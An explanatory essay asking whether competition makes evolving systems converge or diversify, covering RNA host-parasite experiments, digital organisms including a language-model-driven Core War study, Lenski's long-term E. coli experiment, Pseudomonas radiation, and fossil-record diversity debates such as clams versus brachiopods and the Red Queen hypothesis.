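Extra resources can increase or reduce diversity in these models. If the total number of strands stays fixed, more building blocks usually mean fewer types, because free strands copy before they have much chance to pair up, which weakens the self-limitation. If extra resources support a larger population instead, more types can coexist. Likewise, Paczkó and colleagues found in a simulation with a variable population that cutting the inflow of building blocks turned coexistence into survival of the fittest.

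### RNA that makes its own copying enzyme

The short RNA of 1967 depended entirely on enzyme supplied from outside. Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, began with an RNA of about 2,040 nucleotides that carried the gene for a Qβ replicase. They enclosed it in water droplets in oil, with the molecular machinery bacteria use to make proteins. In each round, they let the RNA make replicase and copy itself for five hours. They then replaced 80% of the droplets with fresh ones and stirred hard so that droplets merged and split.

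Within two rounds, the droplets contained RNA of about 220 nucleotides that, like the winners of the 1967 experiment, had lost the replicase gene and copied quickly. These short molecules were parasites, which could copy only with enzyme made from the longer RNA, their host. Unlike those winners, they could not replace their ancestor, because a droplet without hosts would have produced no enzyme.

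In the early rounds, host and parasite numbers rose and fell in turn. Both then evolved. When the researchers put the original host together with a parasite from round 13, the host less than doubled while the parasite multiplied about 200-fold. The most common host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold with the same parasite. New parasites of about 1,000 and 500 nucleotides appeared later. For most of this period, though, one host lineage after another dominated, and none coexisted stably with the rest.

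Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, continued the experiment to 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours. By the end, the single ancestor had given rise to three host lineages and two parasite lineages. Their shares fluctuated widely until about round 190, with some host lineages going from undetectable to almost all of the host population. All five remained present over the last 50 rounds or so.

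To test whether the types could sustain one another, Mizuuchi and colleagues copied the most common RNA from each lineage and started a new experiment with equal amounts of all five. One host soon disappeared, possibly because it depended on an RNA they had not isolated. The other four persisted together for at least 22 rounds. They also did so when the parasites started at a hundredth of the hosts' concentration.

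The enzyme of one surviving host, Host 2, could copy all the others. Host 1 could use this enzyme or its own. One parasite could use only Host 2's enzyme, while the other could use any host's. Computer simulations that left out one type at a time suggested how the four supported each other.

| Type removed | What died out in the simulation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | The generalist parasite | The specialist used Host 2's enzyme better |
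| Host 2 | The specialist parasite | No other enzyme could copy it |
| The specialist parasite | Host 1 | Host 2 copied slightly faster and resisted the generalist better |
| The generalist parasite | Host 2, then the specialist | The specialist burdened only Host 2, so Host 1 replaced it |

The parasites kept the hosts in balance by harming them differently, much as specialised predators can help competing prey coexist. The laboratory evidence for this balance is weaker than the evidence from simulations. When the researchers left out Host 2, the specialist did disappear, but the three other tests failed because the missing RNA soon came back through contamination or new mutations.

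The simulations also made each RNA grow in proportion to its own amount multiplied by the amounts of the hosts whose enzymes could copy it. A host that copied only its own type in an open tube would therefore follow the law with *p* = 2, under which an early lead can determine which type wins, but shared enzymes and parasites changed that result.

Two further runs also diversified into several hosts and parasites, with different mutations from the main run. Both started with droplets from about round 75 of the original experiment, so they show that the later history was repeatable but not that any single ancestor would have diversified. The newer experiments also used droplets and lasted almost ninety times as long as the 1967 experiment, so their greater diversity can't be attributed solely to the RNA making its own enzyme. The researchers also continued to supply the machinery for making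 proteins, without which none of the RNAs could have replicated.

Cooperation between RNAs can easily collapse. In *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*, Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023) paired an RNA encoding the replicase with one encoding an enzyme that makes CTP. Each depended on the other's product. In a control run with steady fivefold dilution, parasites multiplied until both cooperators became undetectable. The pair lasted 79 rounds when the researchers switched to hundredfold dilution for a few rounds whenever the RNA reached a certain concentration, before the parasites could spread.

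In that longer run, some of the cooperators joined end to end into a single molecule that carried both genes. Its mutations differed from those of the separate RNAs, which suggests it had persisted as a partly distinct lineage. Its concentration stayed below a tenth of that of either separate RNA, but it shows that selection doesn't always make replicators shorter. A joined molecule takes longer to copy, but it always carries both genes into the same droplet.

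### Self-copying programs

Programs can evolve parasites too. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built for self-copying programs. The programs competed for processor time and for space in a memory of 60,000 instructions. The simulated machine kept them from running on real computers as viruses, and its small instruction set made random changes less likely to break them. Ray put in an 80-instruction ancestor that could only copy itself.

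Shorter programs soon evolved. According to Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. But Ray also found parasites, which lacked part of the copying code and ran a neighbouring program's code instead. Because they were shorter, parasites had an advantage when they were rare. As they spread, hosts became scarcer and many parasites failed to find one, so neither hosts nor parasites eliminated the other in runs without mutation.

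With mutation, some hosts became immune, and some parasites then evolved a way around the immunity. Other hosts became hyper-parasites, which used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. Communities of hyper-parasites could be genetically uniform until cooperating groups evolved, which new cheats then invaded. Tierra didn't move steadily towards either diversity or uniformity. New types could spread by exploiting a common type, but a good enough defence could stop them.

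Diversity can also arise without parasites. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues used Avida, another system of self-copying programs. Programs earned extra energy by performing any of nine logic functions. Each function drew on its own limited resource, so the reward per program shrank as more programs performed it. The researchers started with a program that could perform none of the functions and kept the population at 3,000 and thoroughly mixed.

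They then varied the inflow of all nine resources together, over six orders of magnitude. At the lowest inflow, performing the functions took more energy than it returned, and the programs kept using the basic energy that their ancestor had used. At intermediate levels, a single ancestor gave rise to as many as six species, each of which used at least one resource more than any other species. In one example with six species, each could increase again when rare, so their coexistence was stable. The species divided the resources differently between runs.

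At the highest inflow, one species took over. The resources for the simplest functions were so plentiful that the whole population could live on them, so a program gained nothing by performing a harder function that few others used, and only copying speed mattered. With population size fixed, abundant resources reduced diversity in Avida, as they did in the model of Kovács and colleagues. The nine possible niches supported several species only while resources were scarce enough for competitors to deplete them.

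### Do programs evolved by a language model become alike?

A more recent experiment used an AI model to design the competitors. In Core War, a game from 1984, small programs called warriors fight in a shared memory, and each tries to make its opponents crash. Some scatter destructive instructions, some search for enemies before attacking, and some spread copies of themselves. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors, and battles to determine which ones to keep. In each round, the system evolved a new warrior to defeat the champions of earlier rounds. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that organisms must constantly evolve just to keep up with their rivals.

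Programs evolved against a single human-written warrior were narrow specialists. Together they beat or matched 283 of 294 human warriors, but each beat or matched only 28% on average. Programs evolved over many rounds against a growing list of opponents became better at handling warriors they had never faced.

Kumar and colleagues carried out 96 separate runs from different starting warriors. They measured each warrior's behaviour by its scores against 317 human-written warriors, and its code by a numerical summary of the text from another AI model. The warriors' behaviour became more alike across runs, while their code remained as varied as before. This is convergent evolution, since the runs never competed with one another.

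The effect was weak. It appeared only in statistics across many runs, and the fitted trend implies that complete convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. The measure of behaviour may exaggerate how alike the warriors became, because two warriors that beat almost every opponent will have similar scores even if they win by different methods. The same language model produced the changes in every run, so its biases may also have pushed the warriors in similar directions.

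The setup provides less evidence about whether varied warriors could coexist. Each run produced a single line of champions, and old champions remained as opponents only because the researchers kept them. The number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the warriors fell by 77% when each new warrior faced up to ten past champions instead of only the latest.

Within each round, variety survived because the search algorithm protected it. The algorithm sorted warriors by how much memory they used and how many parallel processes they started, and a new warrior could replace only the previous best in its own category. When Kumar and colleagues put all the warriors into one category, so that each competed with every other, the search produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds. Variety therefore helped the search find strong warriors, because a poor warrior in one category could be a step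 towards a good one in another. Open competition would have discarded these intermediate warriors.

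## Do evolving microbes diversify or become alike?

In the experiments with RNA and short programs, selection had fairly little to act on. A bacterium has thousands of genes, and its descendants can change what they eat, what they excrete and which part of a container they occupy. Biologists can still start with a single cell, supply a single food and freeze samples along the way. They can then see whether the descendants converge on one best type or divide into several.

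### Twelve populations and one sugar

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. Every day, as the video journal JoVE describes, a researcher moves 1% of each population into a flask of fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold and then run out of glucose. That takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), so an uninterrupted year produces some 2,400 generations. According to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025), the populations had reached 82,000 generations when the team revived them at Michigan State University in September 2025, after a stay in Texas.

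Lenski wanted to know how far evolution repeats itself, as he explains in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*. The populations never mix, so each is a separate run of the same process. He also kept the environment as simple as he could, with glucose as the only limiting food. If one nutrient supports only one type, each flask should have ended up with a single type.

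### What the twelve populations have in common

The populations kept getting better at competing for glucose. The Scientist's *Constant Evolution* reports a comparison of nine of the twelve at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations, in which all nine improved, though at different rates. Marshall, Malerba and colleagues (2022) report in *Long-Term Experimental Evolution Decouples Size and Production Costs* that the cells also roughly doubled in size over 60,000 generations.

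Selection also repeatedly favoured mutations in the same genes. Olivier Tenaillon and colleagues sequenced genomes from all twelve populations over the first 50,000 generations. In the lineages that kept the ancestor's low mutation rate, about half of the mutations that altered a protein fell in just 57 genes, which make up about 2% of the protein-coding genome. The populations never mixed, so this convergence arose independently in each one, not from one lineage replacing the others.

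In an earlier experiment, *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence* (2012), Tenaillon's group kept 115 populations of *E. coli* at 42.2°C, which is stressfully hot for the species, for 2,000 generations. They sequenced one genome from each and found 1,331 mutations at more than 600 places in the genome. Few lines shared the same mutation, but many had mutations affecting the same genes, the same operons (groups of neighbouring genes that a cell switches on together) or the same sets of proteins that work as a unit. Most lines followed one of two routes, changing either the enzyme that reads genes or a protein that makes the enzyme stop reading.

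A gene is typically about a thousand letters long, and many different changes to it can adjust its protein in the same useful way. But only a few proteins control the process that heat disrupts. Selection favours any mutation that has the useful effect, so populations evolving separately are more likely to share the effect than the exact mutation.

### How one sugar came to feed two types

In one of Lenski's populations, samples grew into colonies of two sizes, large (L) and small (S). Both types descend from a single ancestor and have lived in the same flasks since they diverged. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* explains how each has the advantage at a different time of day. L grows faster while there is glucose, and as it grows it releases acetate, a partly broken-down product of glucose. S survives better once the glucose has gone and is better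 at eating the acetate.

Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting Ecotypes in Long-Term Evolution Emerged from Interacting Trade-Offs*, argue that two biochemical limits have kept a single type that does both jobs well from replacing L and S. Faster growth on glucose forces a cell to excrete more acetate and makes it slower to switch to acetate afterwards. As L gets better at growing on glucose, it therefore leaves more acetate for S and starts eating it later. Over more than 14,000 generations, both types went on evolving, but no third strain invaded and replaced them.

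Splits like the one between L and S turned out to be common. Benjamin Good and colleagues sequenced samples of the twelve populations across 60,000 generations and found that nine had split into two lineages that then coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. In a study of antibiotic resistance by Donofrio, Blasius and colleagues (2026), one population contained two lineages that had coexisted for more than 40,000 generations. The researchers had suspected that the two would differ in resistance, but found no consistent difference. Lineages that differ enough to coexist may still be very similar in traits that don't affect their coexistence.

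Takeovers still continued. Alexa Morton, who managed the experiment's daily work in Texas, noticed in 2024 that bacteria from one population, which normally form white colonies on a test plate, were turning red. At 80,000 generations she saw one red colony among about a hundred white ones. At 80,500 the two colours were about equally common, and at 80,767 all 54 colonies were red. The mutation behind the colour makes no difference in the glucose flasks, so it must have spread because the cells carrying it happened to have some other advantage, which Morton had not yet identified.

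Evolved strains can also coexist without the cycle of plenty and hunger that daily feeding creates for L and S. In *Microbial evolution in a simple unstructured environment*, Rosenzweig, Sharp and colleagues (1994) studied *E. coli* that had evolved from a single clone in a tank with a steady inflow of glucose and a steady outflow. The *R*\* rule predicts one survivor in this setting, but three of the evolved strains persisted when the researchers mixed them again. The strains differed in how much acetate and glycerol they released and took up, so some fed on the waste of others, which biologists call cross-feeding.

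Later genome sequencing, reported in *Ex Uno Plures*, showed that the most common strain's lineage had split from the others early in the experiment. It also revealed a fourth strain, which differed from one of the three survivors by only two letters of DNA and could not be kept in the steady mixture. The tank seems to have supported three strains that lived in different ways, but not two that lived in the same way.

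In such a community, a role can reappear after the lineage that filled it is removed. In *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential*, Ascensao, Denk and colleagues (2024) separated pairs of coexisting types from Lenski's experiment and let one type evolve alone. It consistently split into two again, and the new type could coexist with its parent. Even communities more than 30,000 generations apart rediversified in similar ways. The replacement grew much like the type it replaced but differed in how it responded to and survived starvation.

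By-products can support a second type only if the first type releases them where others can reach them. In the flasks, all the cells share the glucose, so a cell that eats slowly and wastes little leaves more for its competitors. Van Raay, Stolyar and colleagues (2021) moved bacteria from the experiment into droplets of liquid in oil, where each cell's descendants had their own food supply. Selection there favoured types that produced more cells from the same amount of food. Many of these took up glucose more slowly and released less waste, which would leave less for a second type to live on.

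### A new food

The liquid in Lenski's flasks also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved a type that could. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that this type's descendants became dominant and then diversified, but that none of the other eleven populations had evolved the same ability after thirty years.

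The citrate eaters at first coexisted with their relatives. They released succinate, fumarate and malate, and both groups evolved to grow on these. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023) conclude that the flask had gone from one limiting resource to at least five, some shared by the two groups and some divided between them.

This coexistence ended after more than 10,000 generations, when the bacteria that could not eat citrate vanished. Caroline Turner, Zachary Blount and Lenski revived samples frozen before the loss and reran 500 generations of evolution forty times. The missing type survived in every run, and it could also reinvade the population that had lost it. In 2015 they concluded that an accidental disturbance in conditions had probably killed it off. Its advantage when rare had protected it from competitors but not from accidents, and once extinct it could not return to the flask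 by itself.

### Still and shaken flasks

Different types of bacteria can also live in different parts of the same container. In *Adaptive Radiation in a Heterogeneous Environment*, Rainey and Travisano (1998) grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that needs oxygen, in small containers of broth. Every population began with one type, which forms smooth colonies. In containers left standing, many new types appeared within three days, and the same three types dominated each time. Cells of one type, the "wrinkly spreader", stick together in a mat on the surface, where they can reach both the oxygen above and the food below. The researchers saw no new types in containers that they shook.

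They then removed the structure from populations that had already diversified. After ten populations had stood for a week, they used a sample from each to start one still container and one shaken one. Over the next two weeks the still populations stayed diverse, while the shaken ones quickly lost their variety. When the researchers moved shaken populations back to still conditions after a week, diversity returned. The lost types need not have survived in small numbers, since the smooth type can produce new ones within days.

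To find out why the types persisted together, Rainey and Travisano mixed them in pairs at about 100 to 1 and waited seven days. A harmless genetic marker let them distinguish the descendants of the rare type from new mutants of the common one. The rare type gained in five of the six combinations, growing between about 1.5 and 2.2 times as fast as the common one. In the sixth, the "fuzzy spreader" could not invade a population of wrinkly spreaders. Its survival in the full community seems to depend on the balance between the other two types, which arises because the wrinkly spreaders' mat gets too heavy and sinks when they become too common.

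Shaking removed the separate places to live, but the bacteria still competed. Food can also create niches. In a later experiment, researchers kept *P. fluorescens* well mixed but fed it a complex mixture of foods, and each population evolved into a varied community.

Resident species can also occupy open niches before a newcomer diversifies into them. In the eight-week experiment in *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* (2025), *E. coli* evolved a second type in every container where it grew alone, but in none where it grew with *P. fluorescens*. In *Unilateral cross-feeding constrains adaptive evolution*, populations of another *Pseudomonas* species had about eight distinct lineages after 800 generations alone, but about five when they evolved with a partner species.

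*Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut* reports a similar contrast in *E. coli* that researchers introduced into mice. In mice with no resident strain of *E. coli*, the introduced bacteria split into types that lasted for more than 6,000 generations, but alongside a resident strain, one successful variant after another swept through their population. Adding a competitor can therefore increase the number of species or strains while reducing the variety that evolves within each.

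### Does a rare type always gain?

Many experiments measure a mutant's fitness once, at a single starting share, and assume that the result holds at every other share. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, checked this with mutations that had spread early in Lenski's experiment. They marked competing strains with red or yellow fluorescent proteins and mixed them so that one strain started at about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99%. If its share of the mixture goes from $f_0$ to $f_1$ in a day, its advantage is

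$$s = \ln\frac{f_1}{1-f_1} - \ln\frac{f_0}{1-f_0}$$

A strain that rises from 1% to 2% has an advantage, *s*, of about 0.7. If *s* falls as the strain becomes common, its takeover slows, but it can coexist with its competitor only if *s* drops below zero.

In about 80% of the pairs, the advantage changed with frequency, and in most of these it shrank as the strain became common. It crossed zero in at least two pairs, but not in most. Ascensao and colleagues' simulations suggest that when the advantage shrinks without crossing zero, a winning mutation still replaces its rival but takes hundreds of generations longer.

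A simple model explains part of the effect. Suppose a mutant grows 10% faster than its ancestor and the food lasts until the majority has multiplied a hundredfold. When the ancestor is in the majority, the mutant multiplies 158-fold before the food runs out, so the ratio of mutants to ancestors rises by a factor of 1.58 each day. When the mutant is in the majority, the food runs out sooner, the ancestor multiplies 66-fold, and the ratio rises by a factor of only 1.52. The mutant's advantage is therefore smaller when it is common, but this mechanism can never make it fall behind, so the pairs that could coexist must also interact in some other way. The paper's February 2026 revision describes the daily result as a balance of opposing effects at different stages of growth.

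Stable coexistence can be very uneven. *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion* (2025) reports on *E. coli* and yeast that had evolved together for 4,000 generations. The two species reached a stable mixture from a wide range of starting proportions, but only if both had evolved. By the end, *E. coli* made up 85–95% of the mixture.

Competing microbes don't always reach a balance. In *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* (2025), researchers mixed existing strains of yeast and let them compete for six months. In one environment, which contained a detergent, the same strain won in all 20 replicates. In the others, three to five strains remained above 1%, in varying proportions. Early growth rates predicted most of the results.

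### Would evolution repeat itself?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that replaying the history of life would produce a result ["radically different from the road actually taken"](#).

*Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* recounts how this image of replaying life's tape made the question popular. The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris took the opposite view in *Evolution: Like Any Other Science It Is Predictable*. He pointed to features that evolved independently, such as the rotating motors that bacteria and archaea, the two main groups of single-celled organisms without a nucleus, use to swim. He also regarded frozen bacterial populations as the best available approximation to replaying the tape.

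In 2008 Blount and colleagues revived bacteria from different points in the history of the citrate-eating population to see whether the ability would evolve again. They found no new citrate eaters among trillions of cells descended from the ancestor or from the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations produced them more often, so at least one earlier mutation must have made the change possible. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* identifies a mutation that helped. It improved growth on acetate and helped keep the first, weak citrate eaters from dying out. Once they had improved, the same mutation became harmful, and further mutations reversed its effect.

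History matters because the value of one mutation depends on others. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out that if every mutation had the same effect whatever came before it, the order of events would not affect later evolution. Populations can still evolve in similar ways when history matters. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* found that starving populations repeatedly acquired the same adaptations, many of which were useful only after particular earlier ones.

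Population size also affects how predictable evolution is. A large population produces most single mutations many times, so the best one is likely to appear in every flask. When Rainey and Travisano used containers a hundredth of the usual size, the results became far less predictable. Changes that need several mutations in a particular order are rarer, and Gould's argument is strongest for these.

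The microbes evolved most alike in how well they grew and the roles they filled, less alike in which genes changed, and least alike in the exact mutations. One resource could support several roles when its use left usable waste or its supply varied over time or from place to place, and when no single type could be best in every role. Some of the differences among the twelve populations exist because the researchers have always kept them apart. If all twelve were mixed in one flask, the citrate eaters and the many pairs of glucose eaters would also have to survive competition with one another.

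## Does the fossil record show life becoming more uniform?

Lenski's bacteria have competed for about 82,000 generations, but animals have left fossils for more than 500 million years, long enough for a type with even a tiny advantage to replace its competitors. If competition always narrowed life down to a few efficient types, palaeontologists should find fewer kinds of animal in younger rocks, or the same few kinds everywhere. They usually study marine rocks, because shells fossilise well, and they count genera (groups of closely related species), because worn shells are hard to assign to a species.

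### How to count extinct animals

The palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski recorded when each known genus of marine animal first and last appeared in the rocks. He treated a genus as present for the whole time in between and counted the genera present in each interval of geological time. In his curve, diversity rose quickly between about 540 and 450 million years ago, then levelled off or drifted down until the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, 252 million years ago. After that it climbed to far above its earlier level.

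Some of that rise comes from how fossils are collected and counted. Biologists know most living shellfish, so a genus with a single fossil from 80 million years ago and living members today counts as present for all 80 million years. An extinct genus with an equally patchy record counts only up to its last fossil. Young sediments are also often soft, so collectors can sieve out tiny shells that would stay stuck in hard rock.

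Alroy, Aberhan and colleagues (2008), in *Phanerozoic Trends in the Global Diversity of Marine Invertebrates*, counted genera from 284,816 individual fossil finds instead of from first and last appearances. They divided time into 48 intervals of about 11 million years. For each interval they drew fossil collections at random until they had 16,200 specimens, counted the genera, and averaged the results of twenty such trials. They counted a genus only in intervals where someone had found it, and they left out fossils from soft sediments.

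When they applied the old method to their data, diversity in the recent past was 3.7 times as high as in a typical early interval, close to the 3.5 in Sepkoski's data. With the new method, it was only 1.74 times the typical level before the end-Permian extinction. Fossil communities had also become more balanced, with a few common genera dominating less than before. They estimated that a sample of 200 specimens would contain about 11 genera if it came from 445 million years ago and about 19 if it came from the last few million years.

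Drawing equal numbers of specimens makes rich periods look poorer than they were. Suppose one sea has 10 equally common genera and another has 100. Twenty specimens from each would contain about 9 and 18 genera on average, so a tenfold difference would look like a twofold one. Alroy later developed a method that samples each place until the genera found account for a fixed proportion of all the individuals there.

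### Counting region by region

Fossil collectors have also searched different parts of the world for different periods, and a wider search finds more genera. To measure this effect, *Global Phanerozoic biodiversity* sampled records of living sea animals to match the places and numbers of the fossil collections from each period. These differences in sampling alone could account for a significant part of the rises and falls in the fossil curve.

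Close, Benson and colleagues measured diversity within regions of similar size in *The spatial structure of Phanerozoic marine animal diversity* (2020). They found that diversity varied about as much between regions as it did over time, and that the extent of reefs explained much of the difference between regions. In *Reefal regions were biodiversity hotspots throughout the Phanerozoic* (2025), Close's group found that regions with reefs had two to three times as many genera as other regions. Diversity in reef regions has shown no long-term trend since the Ordovician period, which ended about 445 million years ago. In regions without reefs, it roughly doubled after the extinction that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, but soft sediments and a burst of new snails may exaggerate that rise.

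Land animals show a similar pattern. According to *The apparent exponential radiation of Phanerozoic land vertebrates is an artefact*, the area sampled for fossils of four-limbed animals grows fourfold across the last 66 million years of the record, while land area grew by only about 15%. *Controlling for the species-area effect supports constrained long-term Mesozoic terrestrial vertebrate diversification* corrects for the area sampled and finds that regional diversity was almost flat for most of the age of dinosaurs. Within about ten million years of the dinosaurs' extinction, regional diversity was three to four times as high as before.

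None of these counts falls towards a few types, but the number of genera doesn't measure disparity, which is how different the genera are from one another. Nearly all of today's basic animal body plans had appeared by about 450 million years ago. Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* that early seas contained more fundamentally different designs than modern seas do. Derek Briggs, Richard Fortey and Matthew Wills tested this for arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs, by comparing measured features of early and living forms. In 1992 they reported that early arthropods were about as varied as today's.

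### Is there a ceiling on diversity?

Sepkoski explained the levelling-off with the equation that ecologists use for a population filling its habitat. If *D* is the number of genera, *r* their growth rate when there are few, and *K* a ceiling set by the available niches, then

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = rD\left(1-\frac{D}{K}\right)$$

Growth is nearly exponential while *D* is far below *K*, and it stops when *D* reaches *K*. Other palaeontologists argued that marine life has been growing exponentially, with interruptions, and is nowhere near a limit.

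The rebounds after mass extinctions are the best evidence for a ceiling. Alroy and colleagues estimate that 78% of genera died out at the end of the Permian, but diversity in the next interval was only 32% lower than before. The number of genera had roughly tripled, from 22% of the old level to 68%, within about 11 million years. If it had kept tripling at that rate, there would now be tens of billions of times as many genera. Diversity grew faster when the seas held fewer genera, as the equation predicts. Alroy and colleagues accept that the ceiling must have moved over time.

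Pedro Cermeño and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2022 using a model of the whole ocean (described by the Ocean Biodiversity Information System, OBIS, 2022). They simulated past sea temperatures and food supplies, moved the continents, imposed the known mass extinctions and let diversity grow separately in each region. In the version that best matched the fossils, less than 2% of the shallow sea floor ever came close to the limit on how many species it could hold. The overall rise in diversity came from a few hotspots that had stayed undisturbed long enough for species to accumulate.

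This model can explain a modest global rise without a global limit, since repeated disasters and shifting continents keep most places from filling up. But it also includes a limit for each region, and near that limit it behaves like Sepkoski's equation. The two sides disagree about how often life has been crowded enough for competition to limit the number of genera. Neither concludes that competition has reduced that number in the long run.

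### Did clams drive out brachiopods?

The total can stay steady while one group replaces another. Brachiopods have two shells and filter food from seawater like clams, but belong to a separate branch of the animal kingdom. Before the end-Permian extinction, they outnumbered bivalves, the group that includes clams, oysters and mussels. There are now about 400 species of brachiopod and 10,000 to 15,000 of bivalve, according to Stanford University's *Researchers confirm cause of Earth's biggest mass extinction* (2026).

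The nineteenth-century naturalist Louis Agassiz thought clams were simply superior to brachiopods, and textbooks long used the two groups to illustrate slow replacement by competition. Steele-Petrovic proposed a plausible mechanism in *The physiological differences between articulate brachiopods and filter-feeding bivalves*, arguing that both groups needed much the same food and space, and that bivalves had considerably more energy per gram of body to spend on offspring.

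In *Clams and brachiopods*, Gould and Calloway (1980) disputed that clams had displaced brachiopods through competition. If they had, brachiopod numbers should have fallen as clam numbers rose. But when Gould and Calloway plotted the times before and after the end-Permian extinction separately, the two groups tended to rise and fall together. Clams overtook brachiopods because that one extinction hit brachiopods much harder.

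Sepkoski replied in 1996 with a pair of linked equations in which each new bivalve genus slowed the growth in the number of brachiopod genera. In 2015 Lee Hsiang Liow and colleagues reported a statistical link between the extinction of bivalves and the appearance of new brachiopods, which suggested that the groups had affected each other after all.

*Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods* (Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues, 2023) used more than 330,000 fossil finds to estimate when bivalve and brachiopod genera appeared and died out. Under Sepkoski's equations, brachiopods should have declined well before the end-Permian extinction, but they were still diverse in the Permian. During the extinction, they died out at almost twice the rate of bivalves. The surviving brachiopod orders returned to their own Permian level of diversity by the Middle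 to Late Jurassic, about 160 million years ago, while living alongside bivalves.

Guo and colleagues found that, from the Permian to the Jurassic, new brachiopod and bivalve genera both appeared more slowly when there were more bivalve genera. This seems to reflect recovery from mass extinctions rather than competition between the groups. Both diversified quickly after mass extinctions, when there were few genera of any kind, and the relationship disappeared in calmer intervals. Its disappearance also weakens the case that a ceiling constrains diversity in ordinary times, at least for these two groups.

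The question isn't fully closed, because Guo and colleagues tested for causes only up to the end of the Jurassic. Much of today's gap opened later, when bivalves diversified rapidly and brachiopods did not, and Guo and colleagues do not know why brachiopods failed to keep up. Counting genera can also miss competition between individuals. In cage experiments, mussels increased deaths among nearby brachiopods, especially where there were no predators. Such competition may be common on a single patch of rock and still have little effect on which groups persist for 100 million years.

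Predators may also have harmed brachiopods. *The demise of large tropical brachiopods and the Mesozoic marine revolution* (Harper and Peck, 2024) suggests that the loss of large brachiopods from shallow tropical seas fits best with the spread of shell-crushing animals.

Differences in how animals tolerate warming are a good explanation for why the extinction was so lopsided. Volcanic eruptions in Siberia warmed the oceans and removed much of their oxygen. Marquez, Penn and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in physiological tolerance to global warming caused the Permian-Triassic transition*, measured how much oxygen living relatives of the two kinds of fauna use at different temperatures. Brachiopods and similar animals can survive on less oxygen than clams, but their needs rise faster as the water warms. In simulations of the warming, brachiopods and similar animals therefore lost more of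 their habitat than clams did. The extinction selected for the ability to survive a rare disaster. A trait that made clams better at everyday competition would have helped them in the extinction only if it also protected them from heat.

### The Red Queen

In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen noticed that in many groups, the chance that a genus or family would die out seemed not to depend on how long it had already existed. If a fraction *q* of the surviving genera dies out per unit of time, whatever their age, the number left from an initial $N_0$ after time *t* is

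$$N(t) = N_0 e^{-qt}$$

This is a straight line on a graph of the logarithm of *N* against *t*, and Van Valen found roughly straight lines for many kinds of animals. This is surprising because one might expect a lineage that has been adapting for 20 million years to be less likely to go extinct than a new one.

His explanation was the Red Queen hypothesis, which the Core War experiment is named after. He argued that species compete for a limited supply of energy, so each improvement in one harms its rivals, prey or hosts. No species gets permanently ahead, so each one's risk of extinction stays about the same. The name comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she has to keep running to stay in the same place.

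If the hypothesis is right, fierce competition can continue indefinitely without producing a final winner. But it predicts that the competitors will keep changing, so it gives no reason to expect a particular way of life to last. Its evidence also has other possible explanations, since random disasters that struck young and old genera alike would produce the same straight lines without any competition. Biologists call the idea that climate and geology drive evolution the Court Jester model. Some later studies of marine genera also found that older ones were often less likely to go extinct, which contradicts the strict version of Van Valen's law.

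Liow and Quental (2025) argue that interactions between organisms must contribute to the patterns in the fossil record, since every organism lives among others, but that how, when and why they do so remain open questions. The brachiopods show the risk of assuming the answer, because biologists had a good explanation of how competition could have harmed them, but most of the harm had other causes.

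### When two continents met

For most of the last 66 million years South America was an island, and its mammals evolved separately from those of North America. It had giant ground sloths, and pouched relatives of marsupials filled the role of large predators. A land bridge formed at Panama around three million years ago, but a few animals had crossed earlier, including ground sloths, which reached North America about nine million years ago.

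The exchange of mammals between North and South America was very unequal. According to *In the Wake of Invasion*, more than half of the mammal genera now living in South America descend from northern immigrants, while only 10% of North American genera have southern ancestors. The northern animals may have had a competitive advantage, but they also came from a larger area with more genera, and they found different habitats to settle in.

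In 1982, Larry Marshall and colleagues counted South America's families of land mammals, a family being a group of related genera. They found 32 before the exchange, 39 soon after it began and 35 today. The number rose as newcomers arrived and then fell more than halfway back, as the theory of a ceiling would predict. About twice as many northern genera as southern ones made the initial crossing, in proportion to the numbers available to cross. The theory didn't predict how many new genera the northern immigrants would produce after they arrived. One group of northern rodents gave rise to hundreds of South American species.

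A takeover by ancestry therefore produced a great variety of new forms, but it also made the continents more alike. Suppose two isolated continents each have 100 genera, with none in common. If they later exchange animals and 30 genera come to live on both, the world total falls from 200 to 170, even though each continent still has 100.

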